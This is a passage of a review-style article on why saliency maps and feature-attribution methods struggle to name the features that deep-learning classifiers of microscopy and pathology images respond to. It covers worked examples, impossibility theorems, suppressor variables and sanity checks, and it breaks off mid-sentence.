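# Limits of explaining deep-learning models for cell and medical images: when the feature a model responds to cannot be named

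## What a saliency map shows, and what it means to name a feature

Deep-learning models can sort microscope images of cells and tissue by disease, drug treatment or genetic mutation, sometimes when trained experts see no difference between the groups. Such a model is a very large formula whose numbers a computer adjusts using labelled examples. Nobody specifies which visual properties the model should use, and the trained formula doesn't list them. Biologists and doctors want to know what they are, because a difference that experts can't see might be a new sign of disease or an artefact of the staining. They usually use attribution methods, which give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the model's output. A saliency map, or heatmap, shows these scores as colours laid over the image.

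In *Revealing invisible cell phenotypes with conditional generative modeling*, Lamiable, Champetier and colleagues (2023) used 200 thin blood smears from a survey in Benin. Microscopists had found no malaria parasites on any of them, but half came from patients who tested positive by qPCR, a laboratory method that detects the parasite's DNA. The team extracted 300 images from each slide and trained a small neural network to sort them by the qPCR result. It reached 74% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. No one could point out a systematic difference between the two groups of images, so it is unclear what the network responds to.

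In *Interpretable deep learning of label-free live cell images uncovers functional hallmarks*, Zaritsky, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) used a network to predict how efficiently melanoma cells from seven patient-derived tumour models spread, based on cues too subtle for a human expert. Other networks separate fruit-fly synapses that look alike to specialists. In each case, researchers need to find the changed feature, the visual property that differs between the two conditions and affects the model's output.

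### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour or fluorescence image as several such grids. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the grid. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds them up, producing a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. The next layer applies its filters to those feature maps. The malaria network has four such layers, and others have a hundred or more. A last step condenses the final maps into one number per class, the score. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights to bring the scores closer to the correct labels. The network can therefore learn any pattern that separates the labels in the training images, whether or not it has anything to do with biology.

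A whole-slide image, a digital scan of a tissue section, is usually too large to process in one piece, and often its only label is a single diagnosis for the entire slide. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical approach. Software cuts the slide into patches at a fixed magnification, and a network turns each patch into a list of numbers, its embedding. Multiple-instance learning (MIL) then treats the slide as a bag of patches, which counts as positive if at least one patch is positive, though nobody has marked which. A pooling step merges the embeddings into one, and a final layer uses it to compute the slide's score.

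### How the maps are made

Attribution methods start from a trained classifier and a single image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 pathology studies that use these methods, and describes how each method works and where it goes wrong on tissue. Here, $F$ is the score of one class and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

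The simplest map is the **input gradient**, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel, so it takes little compute, but the map is noisy. Innani and colleagues warn that slight colour changes, scanner noise or a different stain correction can alter the map, and that it often emphasises edges over tissue structure. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. A gradient also measures only the slope at one point, which averaging does not fix. If a nucleus is already so bright that the score has levelled off, the slope there is close to zero, even though the score would fall sharply without the nucleus.

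**Integrated Gradients** gets round the levelling-off by adding up slopes along a whole path. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", often a black one, and blends it gradually into the real image. The method averages the gradient over the path and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

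In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced steps. The exact scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the map divides the whole difference in the model's output between the image and the baseline among the pixels.

The problem is the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value scores zero whatever its role, so a black baseline hides any feature made up of black pixels. For slides, the inputs are patch embeddings, and Vu and colleagues found the usual baselines unsatisfactory because an embedding of all zeros may carry an unintended meaning and the dataset average leans towards the dominant class. They used patches from slides of the opposite class instead. This is sensible, but the map then shows only what distinguishes this tumour slide from those particular normal slides, and other normal slides could give a different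 map.

**Grad-CAM** works on the network's late feature maps rather than pixels. It weights each feature map by the gradient of the score, averaged over all positions in the map. It then sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Late layers have few positions, so the heatmap is coarse. In a common design, an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to a 7 by 7 grid, and each grid square covers 32 by 32 pixels. At a typical scanning resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, each square is 8 micrometres wide, roughly the width of a nucleus. Innani and colleagues add that Grad-CAM works poorly when an image contains several instances of the same class, and that the pooling step in MIL can weaken or distort the gradients Grad-CAM depends on.

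**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) passes the score itself back through the network. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores again add up to the output. The simple proportional rule becomes unstable where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so several variants exist. They give different maps, which is why Innani and colleagues want authors to report the rule they used.

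Perturbation methods ignore the inside of the network. They change the image and record what happens to the score.

- **Occlusion** covers one square of the image, notes the drop in the score, moves the square along and repeats. Large squares hide several things at once and small ones give noisy results.
- **LIME** divides the image into regions, hides random subsets of them and runs the classifier on hundreds of such copies. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from the regions left visible, and the weights become the map. Repeated runs can disagree.
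- **SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each region's share is the average change in the score when that region joins the others, over all the orders in which the regions could join. Twenty regions already make over a million combinations, so software has to estimate.

All three methods need something to replace the image region they remove. A black or grey square in the middle of a tissue section resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may change because the image looks unusual. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue. They also advise keeping SHAP for models whose inputs already have a meaning, such as cell densities or gland counts. This advice is sound, but it helps least in the malaria case, where there is no list of meaningful inputs.

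**Attention heatmaps** are the usual maps for slides, and they come free with the model. In attention-based MIL a small side network gives patch $k$ a weight $a_k$, the weights add up to 1, and the slide's embedding is the weighted sum $\sum_k a_k h_k$ of the patch embeddings $h_k$. The heatmap paints each patch with its $a_k$. Suppose the final layer is linear, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Then the score is

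$$F = \sum_k a_k\,(w \cdot h_k) + b$$

and what a patch contributes is the product of its attention and $w \cdot h_k$. The heatmap shows only the attention. A patch with a large weight may push the score up, push it down or barely move it. This fits a remark by Innani and colleagues that high attention is easier to read in positive predictions than in negative ones. They also note that the weights can follow differences in stain or scanner, and conclude that an attention map needs the same testing as any other explanation.

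### The right nucleus, and nothing more

*Automatic identification of human spermatozoa with zona pellucida-binding capability using deep learning* describes a classifier that sorts sperm cells by whether they can bind to the outer coat of an egg. On the original images, only about 51.4% of the pixel importance in its saliency maps fell on the sperm cells, and the rest fell on background and debris. After a second network had converted the images, about 91.6% fell on the cells. This is useful for a laboratory to know, since a classifier that depends on debris is likely to fail elsewhere. But even if the map is good, we cannot tell from the 91.6% figure whether the classifier responds to the size or outline of the sperm head, or to the cell's texture or brightness.

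Two classifiers can respond to different features and still produce the same saliency map. For example, a nucleus might have uniform brightness 0.8 on a black background. One toy classifier adds up all the pixel values, so its score depends on both the brightness of the stain and the size of the nucleus. Another counts the pixels brighter than 0.5 (with a steep but smooth step, so that gradients exist), so its score depends only on area. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel of the nucleus 0.8 under the first classifier and 1 under the second, and gives the background zero under both. Plotting software commonly rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, which makes the two maps identical. Yet if the stain fades to 0.6, the first score drops by a quarter and the second hardly changes. For a third classifier that measured graininess, Integrated Gradients would highlight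 the grains, but on Grad-CAM's 8-micrometre squares they would blur together into the same nucleus.

Neither of the identical maps contains an error. A heatmap can show a location, but not which property of the image there the model responds to. Vu and colleagues accordingly distinguish heatmaps, which show where a model focuses, from concept-based methods, which try to explain what it relies on.

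Naming a feature means describing it so that another person can find and measure it in new images without the model. "The nuclei are 5% larger on average" names a feature, because anyone with a program that outlines nuclei can check it, whereas "something about the nucleus" is too vague to measure. A written measuring procedure is enough, even if the feature has no textbook term.

Cell biologists had named features before deep learning. In *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, Serrano, Peters and colleagues (2026) contrast older software, which computes hundreds or thousands of measurements labelled by colour channel, type and part of the cell, with deep networks, whose features are unlabelled numbers. They report that the deep-network features tend to work better, by around 20% in relative terms across the comparisons they collected, but caution that the comparisons differ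 too much for a firm estimate. Labelled measurements can also be hard to interpret. A texture statistic of the nucleus in the DNA channel has an exact definition, but a biologist may have no idea what it means for the cell.

Rotem and Zaritsky took up this gap in a commentary in *Nature Methods*, *Visual interpretability of bioimaging deep learning models* (2024). They argue that deep learning's success on biological images comes at the expense of biologically meaningful interpretation. According to Serrano and colleagues, Rotem and Zaritsky use "explainability" to mean describing the cause of a model's decision and "interpretability" to mean translating that explanation into insight in the relevant field. Under these definitions, a heatmap belongs to explainability and naming the feature belongs to interpretability. Innani and colleagues use the two words differently. They call a model interpretable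 if a pathologist can follow it directly from its structure or outputs, and they use "explainability" for the evidence supplied alongside the output, including heatmaps.

### Why naming fails

Lamiable and colleagues tried class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on their own images and could not interpret the results. They explain that such a map shows where to look, which helps only if the viewer can see the difference there. Viewers may be unable to see it for several separate reasons, which call for different remedies.

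Sometimes a feature changes too little for people to see. *Deep Learning of Cell Classification using Microscope Images of Intracellular Microtubule Networks* (2020) reports a test with images of microtubules, the stiff filaments of the cell's skeleton, in cells under different doses of the drug paclitaxel. Most experts were good at telling treated cells from untreated ones. They had more trouble telling the doses apart because they missed small increases in the entanglement of the filaments, and they tended to put such cells in the lower-dose class. The network was no better than the best expert at the three-way task. The example is useful because the feature already has a name, entanglement, and lacks only a sufficiently fine measurement.

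In other cases no single image contains the difference, because it exists only as a shift in averages over many cells. Lamiable and colleagues compared neurons with a mutation that causes Parkinson's disease to neurons in which gene editing had repaired it. Their network sorted single images with 63% accuracy, and whole wells, the small compartments of a culture plate, with 100%. Such a jump need not surprise anyone. If every image were an independent guess with a 63% chance of being right, a majority vote over 101 images would be right more than 99% of the time. (Real images from one well share their staining and their batch of cells, so they are not independent, and a quirk of the well could pass for an effect of the mutation.)

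Lamiable and colleagues propose as an explanation that cells in the same condition differ more from each other than the conditions do. Suppose a mutation raises some measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation. A randomly chosen mutant cell then exceeds a randomly chosen normal cell about 53% of the time. Looking at examples will not reveal a difference that small, with or without a heatmap. Averages can also obscure what the feature is, because mean nuclear size rises by 1% whether every nucleus grows by 1% or one nucleus in a hundred doubles in size. Serrano and colleagues therefore describe a move towards comparing the full distribution over single cells, which requires more computing and is more affected by badly outlined cells.

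Properties also change together. When Lamiable and colleagues computed 172 standard measurements on the blood cells, about half differed significantly between infected and uninfected patients, all by tiny amounts, and the measurements were highly correlated. The model's feature therefore has too many possible names. If a treatment makes nuclei smaller, denser and brighter at once, a network may use any one of these properties or a blend of them, and its accuracy on real images will be much the same. Finding out which it uses requires changing one property while holding the others fixed. Counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a real image that the model assigns to another class, are one attempt at this.

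Other differences have no name. The differences between the melanoma cells may have been of this kind at first. *Quantitative cell imaging approaches to metastatic state profiling* reports that the cells were mostly round with a bubbling surface, whether or not they came from tumours that spread readily, and that they did not move much. Zaritsky and colleagues therefore expected neither shape nor movement to separate the two groups, and used a network to look for visual information that the standard terms leave out. People can coin a word for such a difference if they can first describe it well enough for a stranger to measure.

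Finally, the cue may be an imaging artefact. Some of the uninfected blood smears seem to have carried more staining debris, which a network could use without learning anything about malaria. The debris would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no bearing on the biology or disease. Debris is easy to name once somebody thinks of it, but experts can overlook shortcuts because they search for names among the things they know about cells.

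### Faithful, plausible, and true of the disease

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert expects. The two are largely independent. Innani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "causal validity" (whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction) and "causability" (whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding). Dead tissue ringed by crowded cells is an established sign of a poor outcome in brain tumours, so a heatmap that highlights it is both faithful and plausible if the survival model depends on it. A map that correctly traces a prediction to the edge of the slide is faithful but clinically meaningless, though it helps the laboratory by exposing a problem with the model. A plausible but unfaithful map is dangerous, such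 as one that highlights well-known cancerous glands even though covering them doesn't change the prediction.

Pathologists mostly check whether a saliency map is plausible. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes a pathologist judging whether a model's high-risk label for a tumour fits a map that marks poorly differentiated cells, and becoming suspicious if the map marks tissue folds or scanner artefacts. This check catches some bad models but cannot show that a model is good, since a map may look right for reasons unrelated to the model. Where experts see no difference between the images, as with the blood smears, they cannot use the check at all because they have no expectation to compare the map with.

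Innani and colleagues' remaining three terms concern the system around the model. Transparency means disclosing the model's design, training data and known failures. Justifiability means that a hospital can defend using the model, and contestability means that doctors and patients can challenge or override its output. A developer could satisfy all three without knowing what feature the model uses.

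Innani and colleagues ask for at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map of the same case, with an account of where the two disagree. Agreement between two gradient-based maps would be weak evidence, because both use the same gradients. They also want deletion and insertion curves, which remove or restore regions in order of their attribution scores and track how the prediction changes, or ROAR, which takes more computation because it retrains the model after the removal. Finally, they want comparisons with expert-marked regions, and repeats across scanners, stains and hospitals. The curves are harder to use on slides because, as Vu and colleagues point out, a MIL prediction can flip after a handful of patches change. Vu and colleagues therefore start from patches of the opposite class and swap in the highest-scoring patches of the target slide, from the top one up to the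 top 500. According to Innani and colleagues, most pathology studies rely on looking at the heatmaps, and only a few jointly test whether the highlighted region moves the prediction, whether it matches a clinical concept and whether the result holds at other sites.

Even a map that passed all these tests would explain the model, not the disease. If the malaria network relied on staining debris, a faithful explanation would identify the debris but reveal nothing about infection. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* applies this to scans of cancer patients on immunotherapy: attribution maps do not prove a biological mechanism, and a map centred on a plausible part of the tumour is a hypothesis to test. For stronger evidence, it recommends looking outside the image and relating what the model has learned to tissue samples, gene activity or the positions of immune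 cells, ideally in a separate group of patients, although a match would still be a correlation.

The need for such evidence depends on the model's purpose. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended. That position is defensible for a diagnostic test, but it does not help a biologist who trained the network in order to learn what a mutation does to a neuron.

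## Mathematical limits on attribution methods

Reading the raw attribution scores instead of the heatmap colours does not, in general, tell models apart. It would have worked for the brightness and area classifiers, whose raw scores were 0.8 and 1 per pixel and whose heatmaps became identical only after rescaling. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that, for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, models that behave in opposite ways can receive exactly the same scores.

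### The same score for opposite behaviour

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is **complete** if its scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as they do in Integrated Gradients. If the baseline is a collection of images, the average output over them replaces $F(x')$. **Linearity** concerns models that are sums of one term per input, $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. A linear method gives input $i$ the score that it would give to the term $f_i$ alone. Both properties sound desirable, because completeness leaves no part of the output unexplained and linearity keeps a pixel's score from depending on unrelated pixels.

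Even when a model has only one input, an attribution that satisfies completeness does not show how the output would change if the input changed. Suppose the input $x$ is the brightness of a nucleus, scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the brightness in the image being explained. If the model's output is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the image, completeness fixes the only attribution score at $1 - 0 = 1$. The models $f(x) = x$, $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ and $h(x) = \min(2x, 1)$ all meet this condition, so all three get a score of 1. But their slopes at $x = 1$ are 1, $-2$ and 0. If the nucleus became 10% brighter, the output of $f$ would rise to 1.1, that of $g$ would fall to 0.77, and that of $h$ would stay at 1.

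Suppose a biologist wants to know whether brightening the nucleus would raise the output, and uses some rule to read the answer off the attribution. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it gives a "yes" when the output would rise, and its specificity is the probability of a "no" when it would not. The theorem uses the worst case for both, meaning the model on which the rule does worst. Since $f$ and $g$ have the same attribution, any rule has to treat them alike. If it gives a "yes" with probability $p$, its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, so

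$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, fair or biased, does equally well without any attribution. With many inputs, completeness alone fixes only the sum of the attribution scores, so the theorem also requires linearity. With both properties, the term for a single pixel can be either $f$ or $g$, and that pixel's score will be 1 in both cases.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough that behaviour near the image does not determine behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this second condition. A linear model does not, because its slope is the same everywhere, so an attribution of 1 would answer the biologist's question. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the result applies to several common uses of attribution: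 describing how a model behaves near an input, detecting shortcuts, and finding a change that would alter the decision.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. In the example, it gives the correct slopes of 1, $-2$ and 0, but these are reliable only for small changes. The negative slope of $g$ suggests that a dimmer nucleus would score higher, which is true down to a brightness of one third and false below that. The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM and attention heatmaps, because their scores do not add up to a difference in output, but this does not make them more informative.

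### Suppressor variables

Biologists usually want to know what differs between the cells as well as how the model behaves. An attribution can mislead them about the cells even if the model only subtracts one number from another.

Suppose the brightness of a nucleus is the sum of a signal, which depends on whether the cell is diseased, and the illumination, which varies between images independently of the disease. The brightness of the background is the illumination alone. A good model subtracts the background from the nucleus to recover the signal. If the signal is 2 and the illumination is 3, the nucleus has brightness 5, the background has brightness 3, and the model's output is 2. The model's weights are 1 and $-1$, so Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives 5 to the nucleus and $-3$ to the background. These scores add up to 2, as completeness requires, but the background on its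 own carries no information about the label. In a brighter image with illumination 10, the output for the same cell would still be 2, but the attributions would be 12 and $-10$.

The background in this example is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label but helps the model cancel noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed this kind of model, along with a noisier version in which the cancellation is imperfect. In the noisier version, the best possible classifier gives the two inputs weights in the ratio

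$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative input and in the suppressor, and $c$ is the correlation between the two. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which Wilming and colleagues use in their plots, and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than that of the informative input. So a strong attribution to the background need not be a sign of bad training. The best classifier for such data has it by design.

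Deletion tests don't expose the problem either. Setting the background to zero changes the output from 2 to 5, so a test that removes regions and measures the change in output will count the background as important. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for two standard tests, pixel flipping and permutation importance. Pixel flipping removes inputs, while permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the dataset and records how much the model's accuracy falls.

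The $-3$ correctly describes the model, because the output would fall if someone edited the image to brighten only the background. But if someone turned up the microscope's lamp, both regions would brighten equally and the output would stay at 2. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that the output of such a model is statistically independent of the suppressor, which makes it unclear what "using a feature" means. The two descriptions are compatible because the first concerns editing pixels and the second concerns the process that produced them. However, the $-3$ is a false positive if it is taken to show that the background distinguishes diseased cells from healthy ones.

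Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to meet a formal requirement, the statistical association property, under which an input may receive non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the label. They list gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among the methods that lack this property. In their view, people who use attributions to check a model, discover something new or choose an intervention assume that the property holds. In one of their examples, the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading, and an attribution method will then highlight age. A doctor could wrongly conclude from this that age is a risk factor.

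In microscopy, the main danger is confusing a suppressor with a shortcut. A map that highlights the background may come from a sound model that corrects for illumination, or from a model that has learned to recognise staining debris. The sperm classifier that placed about half of its pixel importance outside the cells could be either kind of model. Researchers can often tell which by training a second model on the background alone, since only a shortcut predicts the label by itself.

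This check can miss inputs that matter only in combination, and the association property has the same weakness. Suppose two independent measurements are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the label depends on whether their signs agree. Neither measurement alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. A method that strictly obeyed the property would have to give both a score of zero. The property is therefore a reasonable safeguard against suppressors but a poor definition of importance for a network, which can learn such combinations.

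### Stable maps and useful directions

A user may also want an attribution to indicate which change to the input would alter the model's decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies this for people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants. A person can change the input by at most some distance $\delta$. An attribution method is **recourse-sensitive** if its scores always point towards a change that would succeed, whenever one exists within that distance. It is **robust** if the attribution is a continuous function of the input, so that a small change in the input never makes it jump. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on how one measures success, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

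A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the model be $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose that someone can move $x$ by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right works when $x \geq -0.25$, and moving left works when $x \leq 0.25$. The attribution must therefore be negative when $x < -0.25$, where only moving left works, and positive when $x > 0.25$, where only moving right works. If the attribution changes continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero gives no direction, even though moving either way would work at that point.

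Fokkema and colleagues describe a program that checks profile photos. It squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects the photo if the result is too low. When the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help, but the gradient is zero. On such a photo, the gradient methods, SHAP and two versions of LIME all produced flat maps, and following any of them would have left the contrast unchanged. The scores also differed between methods. One version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score, SHAP gave tiny negative ones, and the rest gave zero. These methods would have the same difficulty with a cell classifier that responds to the contrast between nucleus and cytoplasm, whichever is brighter.

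Laboratories have good reason to want maps that stay the same under small variations in staining. For some models, however, if the maps are this stable, some of them will fail to indicate any change to the image that produces the desired outcome. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting the set of all directions that work, which can vary smoothly where a single direction would have to jump. They also prove that the conflict disappears when the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. They call this condition very restrictive, and a deep network has no particular reason to satisfy it.

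### From one image to the whole model

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can use a neural network to understand the world without understanding the network any better than they do now. She thinks saliency maps and similar checks already show enough about how it works. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that the maps show very little. They treat a saliency map as the gradient of the output for one image. It describes a linear approximation of the model near that image, and a similar-looking image may have a quite different map. Collecting many maps does not easily solve this problem, because a strongly non-linear model could require a huge number of them. Even for black-and-white images of handwritten digits, measuring 28 by 28 pixels, there are about $10^{236}$ possible inputs.

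The objection that attribution maps are linear applies to some methods more than others. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path and occlusion makes large changes to the image, so neither relies on a linear approximation at one point. But the objection that a map describes only one image applies to every method in this group.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned a similar intuition into theorems. They start with what a user already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. The prediction for one input rules out some of the models consistent with that knowledge, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label a random sample of other inputs, beyond what the prediction already implied. If the user knows only that the model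 is differentiable, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function can curve away from that slope right next to the point. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. These negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, which supports Räz and Beisbart's doubts about collecting maps.

Explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. The slope of $g$ at a brightness of 1 is $-2$, which alone allows any output at 1.1. If we also know that the second derivative of $g$ never exceeds 6 in size, the output at 1.1 must lie between 0.77 and 0.83. Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for functions with limited slope and curvature and for trees of limited depth. Their proofs cover tabular data, and they leave images to future work. They do note a possible connection to the observation that gradients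 are frequently easier to interpret in networks trained to withstand small perturbations than in ordinary image networks, where people often find them noisy and unreadable.

Scientists also often average explanations of single predictions over a dataset to describe the whole model. They take the mean absolute SHAP value of each input feature and drop the features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model that depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. This can happen because SHAP mixes values from different samples and so evaluates the model on combinations that never occur together. The model's outputs for those combinations can offset the feature's real effect.

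Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the SHAP values. A low average then justifies dropping the input. This would be easy for the 172 measurements that Lamiable and colleagues computed on blood cells. It is much less promising for raw images, because shuffling every pixel independently produces something like television static, and the guarantee would then depend on the network's output on such images.

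### Worst cases and trained networks

Most of these theorems prove that a large class of models contains some model for which a method fails, and none is about the malaria network or any other particular network. Reversals like the one in $g$ may be rare in a trained network, and the Integrated Gradients map of a given blood smear could be an excellent guide to how the network behaves near that smear. But nobody can establish this from the map alone, so a biologist who relies on it needs separate evidence about that network. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained image networks and found results close to chance. That finding is limited to the networks and questions they tried, but it gives some reason to think the theorem matters in practice.

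The suppressor results are limited in a different way, because they describe the best classifier for data in which two inputs share noise, and a real network may not have found that solution. One can test whether a network has learned to correct for illumination by brightening the whole image, then only the background, and comparing the outputs.

### Fixing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues and Haufe and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know before choosing a method. Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers now choose the algorithm first and let it define the problem it solves. The inventors of LIME, for example, never specified which features should be highlighted. Haufe and colleagues would first ask users what information they need, turn this into a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with a known answer.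 They would consider secondary qualities such as robustness last. For a cell biologist, a suitable question might be whether the model's output rises when the nuclei become 5% larger and nothing else changes.

Once the question is this specific, researchers may be able to skip attribution and query the model directly. Evaluating $f$ and $g$ at 1 and at 1.1 is enough to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated evaluation can outperform more complex attribution methods. But a 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, too many to test every combination of changes. The question therefore has to concern a few pixels, or a few properties that each affect many pixels together. The altered images should also resemble real ones, or the results will describe the model's behavior on images that no microscope produces.

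A more basic drawback of direct queries, when the feature has no name, is that they only test a candidate somebody has already thought of. In the malaria case, there isn't an obvious one. Saliency maps may still help here. Räz and Beisbart accept them as useful heuristics, as long as nobody treats a good-looking map as proof that the model is sound. If the maps kept highlighting the edges of the blood cells, for instance, a biologist could start by measuring them.

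A third option is to correct the map. Wilming and colleagues show that Pattern, an older technique for linear models, gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. Pattern replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, computed over the whole dataset. In the nucleus example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the illumination. The background's covariance with the output is therefore zero, while the nucleus's covariance equals the variance of the signal.

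Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended this idea to neural networks with a method called **PatternLocal**. It first fits a weighted sum that imitates the network near one image, as LIME does. Call the output of this sum $\tilde{y}$. The method then goes through the training images, counts those most similar to the image in question most heavily, and measures how each input $x_i$ varies with $\tilde{y}$:

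$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the result stable when there are few similar images. On image benchmarks that contain suppressors, PatternLocal mostly beat the other attribution methods, although in one setting simple edge filters, which don't use the model, did as well or better.

PatternLocal requires representative training images, and a given region has to show roughly the same thing in all of them. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this to hold for medical scans taken from standard views. Cells in a culture dish or a tissue section can lie anywhere and at any angle, so the same pixel position may fall on a nucleus in one image and on the background in the next. Researchers would probably have to crop and align the cell images before applying PatternLocal.

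The correction also means that an input can score highly because it varies with the output, even if the model doesn't use it. If a drug makes nuclei both brighter and smaller, and the network responds only to brightness, the formula still gives nuclear size a high score as well. This may not matter to a biologist who wants a list of differences between treated and untreated cells, but the list won't show which differences the network relies on.

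## Tests with features planted in advance

An attribution method is easiest to check when people already know what the network relies on. They rarely know this for natural images, so experimenters add a cue themselves. They paste a mark onto the training images of one class and train a network on the result. Then they add the mark to other images to see whether the predictions change. If the network ignores the mark, a saliency map that leaves it out may be correct. If the network uses the mark, the experimenters check whether saliency maps highlight it.

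### Scrambling the weights

A more basic control needs no planted cue. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. They randomised the last layer first and worked back towards the input, comparing the map with the original at each step. A map that looks the same after all the weights have been replaced contains no information about what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

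The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. These maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines whatever is in an image without using a network.

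With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image shows through whatever the gradient is. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A heatmap of only the size of the scores does not show this change, so a viewer could easily mistake the map of a randomized network for that of a trained one.

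*Sanity Checks* led some researchers to discard the methods that failed. A 2021 re-run, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found a similar pattern, in which all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambling. Other researchers have doubted whether the test measures what it is supposed to.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that methods can fail the comparison between trained and untrained networks because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. An untrained network may already respond to it, and a trained one should, so a good method could give similar maps for both. They therefore built tasks in which simply highlighting the object would be wrong. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon,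 and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it marked both halves for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their objection applies to many microscopy datasets, where software crops each image around a single cell, because the maps for trained and untrained networks might both highlight the cell.

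Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test compares maps. It commonly uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the same small patch in two maps, $A$ and $B$:

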